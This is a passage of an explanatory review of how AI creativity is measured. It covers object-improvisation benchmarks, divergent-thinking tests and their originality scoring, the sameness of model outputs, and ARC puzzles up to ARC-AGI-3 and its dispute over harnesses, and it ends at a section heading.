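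Comparing the same model's scores across tasks depends less on how those scores compare with people's. The models did worse when the intended use was rare than when it was a common improvisation. People's scores varied less with how common the use was. This fits the idea that models rely more on familiar uses than people do, although a study with 100 tasks could easily miss a moderate effect in people.

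In another version, models saw only the names of the objects and had to request descriptions one at a time. GPT-5.2's score for naming the right object and part fell from 14.2% to 8.3% on the same sample of tasks. It looked at an average of only 2.6 objects before answering, although it could have requested more descriptions. When it got both the object and the part wrong, it had examined the right object only 8% of the time.

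### Trying the solution out

None of these tests required anyone to carry out a plan with real objects. Human raters judged the MacGyver answers from text, and a language model judged the explanations in CreativityBench. The game in EscapeBench responded to each action, but it accepted only solutions its makers had written in advance, so a different use that would have worked in a real room had no effect.

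A robot trial is judged by a physical result instead of a rater's opinion. In the candle problem, for example, the candle falls if the tacks are too weak. The robot also has to recognize objects and judge their size and position, which a written problem would describe. In 2023, Google DeepMind demonstrated this with RT-2, a model that controls a robot arm and was trained partly on text and images from the web. When asked for something to use as an improvised hammer, RT-2 picked up a rock. This tested whether it could find and grasp a suitable object, but not whether it could drive in a nail.

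Failures are harder to interpret, because a robot may lose its grip on the rock even if the model's plan was good. Researchers could test the plan separately from the robot's dexterity by having a person carry it out exactly as written.

These tests provide little evidence about the models of late 2026. MacGyver compared people with models from 2023, and EscapeBench compared them with models from 2024. Qian and colleagues reused 100 MacGyver problems in their 2026 paper, but they tested only GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, and used GPT-5.2 instead of people to rate the answers. Giving GPT-4.1-mini a detailed procedure for listing parts, properties and affordances raised its feasibility score only from 3.44 to 3.52 out of 5, and its answers did worse on creativity. CreativityBench itself included more recent models, up to GPT-5.2, and they found the official answers more often than people did.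 It is unclear whether those models are better at improvising with objects or at reading long descriptions of them.

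## Producing many different ideas, and how originality is scored

Psychologists use the term "divergent thinking" for producing many different answers to an open question, such as what a box could be used for. It gives a person more ideas to choose from, and most popular creativity tests measure it.

By 2023, the best language models matched or beat the average person on these tests. It is less clear what their scores mean, partly because a list of random words can also score highly, and partly because a model may give nearly the same original answer to everyone who asks.

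### Two tests of divergent thinking

In the Alternative Uses Task, people have a few minutes to list unusual uses for an ordinary object, such as a brick. Researchers count the ideas (fluency) and the kinds of idea (flexibility), so using the brick to prop open a door, a gate and a window counts as three ideas of one kind. They also rate how unusual the ideas are (originality) and sometimes how detailed they are (elaboration).

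Fluency, the number of ideas produced, is not very informative for a language model because the model can keep listing uses indefinitely. So when Zhang and colleagues gave the task to people and GPT models, they asked each model for the same number of ideas as a matched person had produced.

In the Divergent Association Task, people name ten nouns that are as different from each other in meaning as possible. A program scores the list using word vectors, which are lists of numbers worked out from the contexts in which each word appears. Words that appear in similar contexts have vectors that point in similar directions. The program measures the similarity of two vectors, u and v, by the cosine of the angle between them:

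cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The distance between two words is 1 minus this similarity, and the score is the average distance over all pairs, times 100:

score = 100 × average of [1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)]

Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. Suppose cat is (4, 3, 0), dog is (3, 4, 0) and book is (0, 3, 4). Each vector has length 5, so the bottom of the fraction is always 25.

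| Pair | Similarity | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | (12 + 12 + 0) / 25 = 0.96 | 0.04 |
| cat, book | (0 + 9 + 0) / 25 = 0.36 | 0.64 |
| dog, book | (0 + 12 + 0) / 25 = 0.48 | 0.52 |

The average distance is 0.40, so the score is 40. Cat and dog lower the score because they are so alike. People's real scores are much higher, with an average of 80.86 for 26,585 people in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026).

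### Three ways of scoring originality

Traditionally, several people rate each answer without knowing who wrote it. People can tell a clever idea from one that is merely odd. But rating thousands of answers takes a long time, and raters have different tastes.

Measuring distance in meaning is faster than asking people to rate originality, and it always gives the same result. A program can also score the Alternative Uses Task this way, by measuring how far each suggested use is from the object. However, distance captures only part of what people mean by creativity. *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis* reports that in a word-association task, distance agreed almost perfectly with people's ratings of novelty but only moderately with their ratings of creativity.

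The weakness is worst in the Divergent Association Task, where the words don't have to be useful for anything. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) drew nouns at random from a dictionary database and scored them the same way as current language models' answers. No family of models beat the random lists. The researchers used newer word vectors in place of the standard ones, which tend to overrate rare words.

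A high score can still be informative about a person, because people have to search their memories for words and cannot easily pick them at random. Models do not seem to pick at random either. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) also tested models with a request for any ten words, and every model scored lower than when it was asked for ten different ones. The models were therefore following the instructions, but doing that well does not require creativity.

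Nakajima and colleagues propose a version in which the words must differ from each other but relate to a cue. For the cue "unity", Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave words such as "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". Random words fail this test because they don't relate to the cue. Smaller models often did best, while more advanced ones chose words that fitted the cue better but were less varied.

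Researchers can also have a language model rate the answers, which is cheap and can take account of more than semantic distance. But the ratings may be consistent and still be wrong. In a preliminary comparison by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, GPT-4's ratings of creative texts were more consistent with each other than human experts' ratings were, but they agreed less well with the experts. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 human judgements of each of many answers to open questions, and found that models' ratings matched people's less well for answers on which people disagreed. This matters for scoring creativity because some people may well love an original idea that others dislike.

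### How models compare with people

Comparisons between people and models have given contradictory results. PsyPost's *Despite the hype, generative AI hasn't outshined humans in creative idea generation* describes an analysis of 17 experiments that found no consistent advantage for AI in originality or usefulness.

*Large Language Models show both individual and collective creativity comparable to humans* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) is one of the broadest comparisons. The researchers gave 13 tasks to five models from 2023 and to 467 people in China, who had good reason to try hard because the tasks were part of an admission assessment for a master's degree. As far as the researchers knew, the tasks were not available online, so they were probably not in the models' training data. Five trained judges rated the answers without knowing which came from people.

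Claude and GPT-4 did best, ranking on average at the 52nd percentile of human scores, and GPT-3.5 did worst, at the 37th. The five models averaged the 55th percentile in divergent thinking and the 59th in problem-solving, but only the 25th in creative writing. In the divergent-thinking tasks, people gave an average of 3.7 valid ideas and GPT-4 gave 12.5.

Sun and colleagues also compared models with groups, since users can ask a model the same question repeatedly. They pooled ten answers from a model with the answers of a group of people, and compared how many of the top-rated answers came from each. The model and the group contributed equally when the group had 8 to 10 people. Beyond ten answers, every two additional answers from a model matched the contribution of about one additional person.

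The method counts highly rated answers, so ten versions of one excellent idea would count ten times. Ten answers from a model may therefore contain fewer different ideas than a group of 8 to 10 people would have. In the same data, the models' answers resembled each other more than people's did.

For the Divergent Association Task, the largest comparison is by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, who used scores from 100,000 people. Several models beat the human average, but none of those they tested, released up to June 2025, reached the average of the top half of people. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, and Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, used the same task:

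| Researchers | Model | Share of people it beat |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Ding | GPT-4, always choosing the likeliest token | 96% |
| Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues | GPT-4, high temperature | 72% |
| Haase and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 82% |
| Haase and colleagues | GPT-4o | 43% |

Raising a model's temperature setting makes it choose less likely tokens more often. This setting is unrelated to the temperature in Copycat. The percentages are not strictly comparable because the researchers used different settings and groups of people.

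Haase and colleagues interpret the low score for GPT-4o as a sign that models' creativity may have peaked, since GPT-4 had done much better in 2023. But GPT-4o is a different model, so its score shows only that a newer model can do worse on this test. Zhuo and colleagues tested more recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across 35 models, larger ones generally scored higher, but the benefit of size shrank. Their fitted curve has the form:

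score = constant + 11.37x − 2.87x²

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of the number of parameters, apparently in billions. The curve peaks at x = 11.37 / (2 × 2.87), or about 2, which is roughly 100 billion parameters. A curve of this shape has to fall after its peak, so it is better evidence that scores level off than that the largest models do worse.

Similar scores can also come from different processes. In Zhang and colleagues' version of the Alternative Uses Task, all three GPT models produced more novel ideas, and more kinds of idea, than people did. People's ideas were more appropriate than those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but not reliably more appropriate than those of GPT-4o. When asked to say whatever came to mind, however, the models produced words that were closer in meaning to their earlier ones than people did. On a task that asks for a word linking three others, the models' wrong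 answers were also closer in meaning to the given words than people's wrong answers were.

### How much one model varies

A single answer is a poor measure of a model's ability. Haase and colleagues ran the Divergent Association Task 100 times on each of 14 models, with a prompt that named the test. The scores ranged from below the 1st percentile of human scores to above the 99th. GPT-4.5 scored above the human average in 94 of its 100 runs, and only Llama 3.3 did so in all 100.

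Scores on the Alternative Uses Task varied less, although each model's best response was about 25 percentile points above its worst. Every model beat the average person, but only 3 of the 1,061 responses (0.28%) reached the top 10% of human scores. The comparison group had 151 people, so the cut-off for the top 10% depended on about 15 of them.

### One original answer or many different ones

A model can repeat the same ideas even when its scores vary. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that "microscope" appeared in 70% of GPT-4's lists on the Divergent Association Task, and "elephant" in 60%. A later version, GPT-4-turbo, included "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists. The most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of their lists.

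A list containing "microscope" and "elephant" can get a high score because those words are far apart in meaning. The score doesn't measure how many other lists contain them. Repetition may not matter to one person using the model, but if a thousand people use it to think of ideas, many will get the same one.

Jiang and colleagues studied this problem using 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with a chatbot. They collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models, represented each whole answer as a vector, and measured similarity as for word vectors. In 79% of model-request pairs, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers to unrelated requests had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2.

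Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the Qwen family produced exactly the same one, beginning "Empower Your Journey". DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, also shared whole phrases in an advertisement for iPhone cases. If different models tend to produce similar ideas, asking several of them would add less variety than asking several people.

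In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to unrelated requests are a poor comparison. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles an advertisement, even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. Using answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected, they compared pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. The typical similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs were above 0.8.

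In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8. This is still two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas, so the better comparison reduces the effect but does not remove it.

The two groups also disagree about Jiang and colleagues' best-known example, in which models wrote metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues describe two clusters of answers, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 of the original answers, 90% mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving. The description of two clusters was wrong, but the answers look even more uniform than it suggested.

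Neither group has a proper comparison with people. The river is an ancient metaphor for time, and many people would probably choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but abandoned the results because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Whether sampling or prompting restores variety

The simplest way to get more varied answers is to raise the temperature. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, this made GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's ideas less alike but had no consistent effect on the judges' creativity ratings. On the Divergent Association Task, a higher temperature reduced GPT-4's repetition and raised its score. However, too high a temperature tends to make longer text incoherent.

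Jiang and colleagues tried a sampling method called min-p, which excludes tokens much less likely than the most probable one and so allows a higher temperature. It reduced the most extreme repetition, but 81% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.7. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p's failure is weak evidence about other methods, because human ratings collected by min-p's developers do not show that it increases variety.

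They tried changing the prompt instead, comparing a plain request for a metaphor with five other wordings across 15 models and 12 topics. In one wording, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they told it to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. All five wordings made the answers more varied by most of the measures they used.

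The researchers also had a language model identify the main idea of each answer, and calculated the effective number of ideas:

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that express idea i. Four equally common ideas give an effective number of 4, while one dominant idea and three rare ones give a number closer to 1. The most common idea's share of the answers that could be classified fell from 48% under the plain prompt to about 35% under the two most effective wordings. But the effective number rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The labelling model also failed to classify about twice as many answers with those wordings, so some of the apparent variety may have come from vague answers.

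A better prompt can therefore steer models away from the most obvious answer, but there is no good evidence yet that it gives them many more ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the models could already produce the alternatives, since some answers to the plain prompt included rarer metaphors. Most of these came from five models that listed several metaphors instead of choosing one. Of the answers to the plain prompt about time that gave a single metaphor, 85% used the river. Asking for a list may therefore be a good way to get past a model's first choice.

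### Working with a person or with AI

People often use models as partners, so a model's lack of variety could affect their ideas as well. Lai, Beaty and colleagues compared 68 pairs of people with 72 people who each worked with GPT-4o. The partners took turns listing unusual uses for objects and writing short stories. McAuliffe (2026), in *Q&A*, an interview with two of the researchers, gives these figures for the listing task:

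| | Two people | A person and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per object | about 10 | about 12 |
| Words per idea | about 3 (people) | about 13 (GPT-4o) |

At first, the pairs that included GPT-4o seemed to have more original ideas, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for how much longer the model's answers were. "Use it as a rustic bookend for a shelf of travel guides" may look more original than "bookend", although the idea is the same.

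The human pairs' ideas were also more different from each other, and the difference grew as they kept working together. Some of this is expected, because all 72 people in the other group had the same partner, GPT-4o, and the researchers counted its ideas along with theirs. But people's own ideas were also less varied in that group. *Creative or Uncreative Partner* concludes in its abstract that working with AI harmed people's own responses.

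That conclusion holds only relative to working with a human partner. The reported comparison does not include people working alone, so it cannot show whether GPT-4o narrowed people's thinking or the human partner broadened it. Lai suggests that people may have been less engaged when working with AI, and Beaty suggests that each human partner brings different experiences. GPT-4o was also an old model when the results appeared in 2026.

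Whether mixing people and AI increases variety depends on what the mix is compared with. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), stories from networks of people and AI agents became more diverse over time than stories from networks of AI agents alone. A group of models may therefore gain variety when people join it, even though a person may lose variety by replacing a human partner with a model.

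### Whether the tests predict creative problem-solving

Among people, divergent thinking is related to creativity outside the laboratory, but not very strongly. *The Role of Semantic Associations as a Metacognitive Cue* cites studies that found moderate to large correlations between the Alternative Uses Task and achievement in the arts and sciences. Haase and colleagues cite a broader analysis that found an average correlation of 0.27 between divergent thinking and measures of creativity, which means divergent thinking accounts for about 7% of the variation in those measures.

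People who do well on the Divergent Association Task also tend to do better on the Alternative Uses Task and on insight problems. According to its *About the task* page, however, the Divergent Association Task measures "only a sliver" of creativity.

These correlations cannot be assumed to hold for language models. A person who names ten unrelated words may be good at searching memory widely, which would help with other problems too, whereas a model may do well because its training data described the test. When Haase and colleagues mentioned the test by name in otherwise identical instructions, Claude 3.5 rose from the 49th percentile to the 78th. The name may have prompted the model to draw on information about what earns a high score, which would not help it solve practical problems.

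There is some evidence that models' scores carry over to other tasks. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on the Divergent Association Task and on measures of creative writing. But the writing measures, like the task, relied on distance in meaning, and GPT-4 was the stronger model in most respects. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that models that were better than people at listing unusual uses were worse than people at changing how they represented a problem.

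To test directly whether originality scores are a useful guide to creative problem-solving, researchers could give many models both a divergent-thinking test and a set of new practical problems with checkable solutions. The scores would be a useful guide if the models with the highest scores also solved more of the problems than other models of similar general ability. None of these comparisons included such a test.

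## Working out an unfamiliar rule from little evidence, tested by the ARC puzzles

Unlike a test of divergent thinking, which accepts many answers, a puzzle from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) accepts only one, and the solver has to infer the rule behind it from a few examples. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first ARC puzzles in 2019, and language models failed most of them for years. On the newest version, released in March 2026, the best score rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in under six months. There is dispute over how much of that rise came from better models and how much from the software that ran them.

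### Learning efficiency instead of skill

Chollet distinguishes skill from intelligence. According to the news site The Decoder, he compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building roads to new places. Developers can give a system skill through practice. AlphaGo, for example, played millions of games against itself, far more than any person could.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If two systems end up equally good at a task, the one that started with less relevant knowledge or needed less practice is more intelligent. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs contests on the puzzles, likewise defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

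This comparison between people and machines is fair only if both start with similar knowledge. ARC puzzles therefore assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, which includes the ideas that objects persist as they move, that one shape can be inside another, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. According to the Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the newest version also avoids letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". Each puzzle has its own rule, unlike the digit matrices that GPT-3 solved, which shared a few kinds of rule.

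### A small worked puzzle

Real ARC puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, which language models usually receive as numbers. This made-up example is much smaller but works the same way, with a dot for an empty cell.

```
Example 1      2 2 . .        2 2 . .
               2 . . 5   →    2 . . .
               . . . .        . . . .

Example 2      4 . . .        . . . .
               . . . .   →    . . . .
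               . 7 7 .        . 7 7 .

Test           . . . 6
               3 . . .   →    ?
               3 3 . .
```

In the first example, the 5 disappears and the 2s stay. The rule might be "erase every 5", "keep the shape nearest the top" or "keep the largest shape". The second example rules out the first two rules, because it has no 5 and the top shape disappears. Keeping the largest shape fits both examples. In the test grid, this rule erases the 6 and leaves the three 3s.

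Other rules fit, such as "erase any cell that stands alone" and "keep the colour that fills the most cells". They give the same answer on this test, so a correct answer doesn't reveal which rule the solver found.

### Searching for a program

A computer can try to solve such puzzles by treating the rule as a short program. Here the program would find the shapes, pick the largest and erase the rest. A solver can try combinations of simple operations from a library until one turns every example input into the right output. It then runs that program on the test grid.

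The winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles this way, using operations that people had written by hand. Most ARC solvers of the next three years used the same approach. The computation it needs grows quickly with program length, because a library of 100 operations allows a million programs of three steps and ten billion of five. The search also cannot find a rule that needs an operation missing from the library, so it is a clear case of what Boden calls exploring a space without changing its rules.

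When several programs fit the examples, a common way to choose between them is to prefer the shortest. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a solver that looks for the program that best compresses the examples. AlexNot uses no neural network and solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025, in about 30 seconds of processor time each.

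A language model can also write the candidate programs. Other software runs each program on the examples and reports any errors. The model then revises the program and tries again. ARC Prize called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop" because so many entrants used such cycles.

### Adapting the model to the puzzle

A model's parameters normally stay fixed while it answers questions, but in test-time training the solver adjusts them for each puzzle. Two or three examples are too few to train on, so the solver makes more by rotating the grids or swapping colours, applying the same change to input and output. In the worked puzzle, turning both grids upside down gives another valid example of keeping the largest shape. After a short round of training, the model predicts the test output. The rule then exists only in the adjusted parameters, so nobody can read it as they could a program.

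Test-time training reached 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2024. In 2025, a team from the chipmaker NVIDIA combined it with computer-generated practice puzzles and won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 24%. Case and Danger later combined AlexNot with NVIDIA's solver and scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which suggests that the two solvers succeed on partly different puzzles.

In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training a small network from scratch on the puzzles alone, without the test answers, in an hour and a half. It solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Because the network had no other training data, it could not have recalled solutions from the web. But Vakde points out that the training puzzles contain every concept the evaluation puzzles need, so the network had to apply familiar concepts to new puzzles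 without having to discover those concepts itself.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet said that language models had taken four years to get from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within the contest's spending limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, but the test puzzles were not public. Chollet said o3 adapted to new tasks in a way that GPT models never had.

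ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format but puzzles that required solvers to combine several rules. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. ARC Prize (2025) reported that, at launch, language models without extended reasoning scored 0% and reasoning models scored below 10%, although at least two people had solved each puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won that year's contest with 91.25% on the private puzzles, and that four teams passed 85%. The Foundation announced the results on 4 December.

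The fixed format is a weakness because developers can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the correct solutions. The Foundation believes that the leading models have been trained on similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. As evidence, its technical report cites the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3, which referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses that colour code, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

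This is good evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC puzzles, but it doesn't show how much they raised its score. Still, a solver that has practised on a million similar puzzles has not learned efficiently in Chollet's sense, even if the next puzzle is new.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the still grids with turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. A language model is told little more than that it is playing a game and should try to win.

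An imaginary game of this kind might show a small square, a wall, a yellow tile and a ring. The player finds that pressing keys moves the square, and that a gap opens in the wall whenever the square crosses the tile. The player learns the goal when the square reaches the ring and the first level ends. A later level might have two walls, and a yellow tile that opens one and closes the other. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan a route to it, whereas the earlier puzzles supplied all the evidence at the start.

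The Foundation built 135 games and published 25 of them. It made the hidden games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. The designers treated two games as probably too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that each game was solved by someone, not that a typical person solves them all.

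### How the games are scored

The score compares the number of actions a player takes with the number people needed. For each level, let h be the human baseline and a the AI system's count. The baseline is roughly the median among the people who finished that level on their first attempt. The score for the level is:

S = (h / a)²

A level can score at most 115%, so that one lucky shortcut does not distort the result. If people need 10 actions and the system takes 100, the level scores only 1%. Later levels count for more, because the first level is easy enough to pass by chance. For a game with n levels, of which the system finishes the first k, the score is:

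E = (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + k·Sₖ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

Each game's score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels finished, so extra speed on early levels cannot make up for missing later ones. The total score is the average over all games.

Suppose a system finishes three levels out of five:

| Level | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
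| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3 |
| 4 | – | not finished | 0% | 4 |
| 5 | – | not finished | 0% | 5 |

The weighted sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 2.25, and dividing by 15 gives a score of 15%. Without squaring, the score would be 23%. Squaring penalizes systems that find a solution by trying everything. The winning entry in a 2025 preview contest, a network that learned which actions changed the screen and explored those, scored 12.58%.

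The formula counts only actions in the game. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, a system can think for any length of time between moves without losing points. The score therefore measures how much evidence a system needs from the game, not how much computing it uses to interpret that evidence.

### From 0.5% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on the hidden games, the best result of any leading model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%. Models from the next few months did little better, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scoring below 1%. The Foundation examined 160 runs by these two models and found recurring patterns of error, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

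In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Foundation's standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which preserved its reasoning from one move to the next. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

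ARC Prize observed that Astra turned the games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. This resembles the older method of searching for a program, except that the notation came from the model. Other researchers have built the step of writing down rules into a harness. *Schema* (2026), for example, has an agent work out the rules of an unfamiliar game and write them as a program.

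Because the games were hidden, Astra is unlikely to have memorized their solutions. OpenAI could still have trained it on many similar games, and the Foundation had warned that such training would raise scores without improving performance on anything else. The designers tried to limit this by making the hidden games unlike the public ones, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what Astra was trained on.

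How Astra compares with people also depends on which people are chosen. In July, OpenAI used the Foundation's records to estimate that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. Those games are easier than the hidden ones, so Astra probably beat the average tester even with the standard harness.

Astra learned from fewer actions than most people, but it cost far more. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The Foundation paid its testers $115 to $140 for a session in which they tried about nine games, plus $5 for each game solved, or roughly $20 a game.

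### The dispute over the harness

The Foundation wanted its official scores to measure the model rather than the skill of whoever built the harness, the software around the model. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, it therefore tested all models with the same simple harness and no tools. The technical report supports this choice with an experiment in which researchers built harnesses for a few public games and then tried them on others. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. To show how far a harness can inflate a score, the Foundation also released one that gets 100% on the public games by replaying a person's moves.

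The Foundation concludes from the Duke result that models had no trouble reading the grids. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues instead that perception limits scores more than planning does. The Duke result cannot settle the disagreement because the harness let the model process its past observations with Python code, which may have helped the model interpret them.

OpenAI made a different objection in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. The model could see its earlier moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

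OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other summarizes a long record instead of deleting its beginning. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from before Astra, improved its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI's case is strong, because neither setting contains any knowledge of the games. The Foundation's experiment concerned harnesses that people had designed for particular games, so its results have little bearing on these settings. The human testers could also remember what they had just been thinking. Poor record-keeping also held models back in EscapeBench.

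The standard harness, however, lets a model carry forward any notes it writes, so a model that loses track has partly failed to write down what it would need. Deciding what to record is part of learning an unfamiliar task. A common harness also lets people compare companies on equal terms, whereas outsiders cannot read the private reasoning that OpenAI's settings preserve.

ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score, on the grounds that they answer different questions. It calls the second kind of harness a Provider Adapter. Astra's scores show how much the choice matters:

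| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning raised the score a lot with the standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. This fits OpenAI's explanation, because a model that must work out the game again every turn benefits more from extra reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, adds that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none.

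Constantin rightly objects to a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two models used different harnesses. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. But the article's title goes too far, because the harness alone cannot account for Astra's score. GPT-5.6 Sol also had its reasoning preserved in OpenAI's experiment, and it scored only 38.3% on the easier public games.

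The gap between harnesses remained in December. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2%, so the choice of harness can also change which company appears to be ahead.

Entrants in the ARC-AGI-3 contest must publish their solutions, which have to run offline, so they cannot use the leading companies' models. The research group Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. According to ARC Prize, its mid-year entry was a small open language model that treated each game as a programming problem and played by writing and running Python. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won the best paper prize for an approach that gives a model a full record of what it has seen and done and lets it search that record with code.

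### Whether a right answer rests on the right rule

In the worked puzzle, three rules lead to the same answer and only one involves comparing the sizes of shapes, so a solver can get it right without comparing sizes. In 2023, Melanie Mitchell, who had built Copycat with Hofstadter, published ConceptARC with two colleagues to detect such shortcuts. They chose 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different", and wrote a group of ARC-style puzzles around each. The details vary within each group, so a solver should need to grasp the concept to solve every puzzle. People did much better than GPT-4 and the best programs from the 2020 contest.

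A new test grid with a block of four green cells and three separate pairs of blue cells could distinguish the three rules in the same way. Keeping the largest shape would leave the green block, keeping the most common colour would leave the six blue cells, and erasing lone cells would change nothing.

In 2025, Mitchell's group gave ConceptARC to reasoning models, including o3, and asked them to state the rule as well as the answer. When the models received the grids as numbers, the best of them matched people's accuracy, but they were more likely than people to give a rule based on a surface pattern. When the models received images, their accuracy fell sharply, but they often stated the intended rule and then applied it wrongly. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' ability when the grids were given as numbers and understated it when they were given as images. A stated rule is also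 imperfect evidence, because a model can describe one rule and use another.

The games in ARC-AGI-3 make it harder to succeed with a wrong rule. A player who misunderstands the yellow tile may still pass the first level, but will probably waste actions or get stuck when a later level uses the tile differently. Astra's low action counts are therefore better evidence that it found the real rules than a correct answer to a single grid would be. Comparing the rules Astra wrote down with each game's code would be a more direct check.

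### Why ARC-AGI-4 is about invention

Faisal reports that the Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that target an "invention gap" by requiring new ideas instead of applying known ones. Franceschelli and Musolesi suspect that the designer of such a test has to make the conceptual leap first, which would make the test hard to design.

The organisers want to try because ARC-AGI-3 does not test invention. A player can win every game by discovering the rules and goals its designers set. ARC Prize considers Astra's result real progress but does not claim that Astra is AGI, reasoning that games with fixed rules and goals lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

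## How researchers tell a new solution from a remembered one

Any test of invention, including the planned ARC-AGI-4, has to separate answers a model works out from answers it has seen in training. Asking the model whether it has seen a problem before is unreliable, so some researchers search its training text or ask questions whose answers could not have been in it. Others train a model themselves so that they know what it was trained on.

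### Searching the training text

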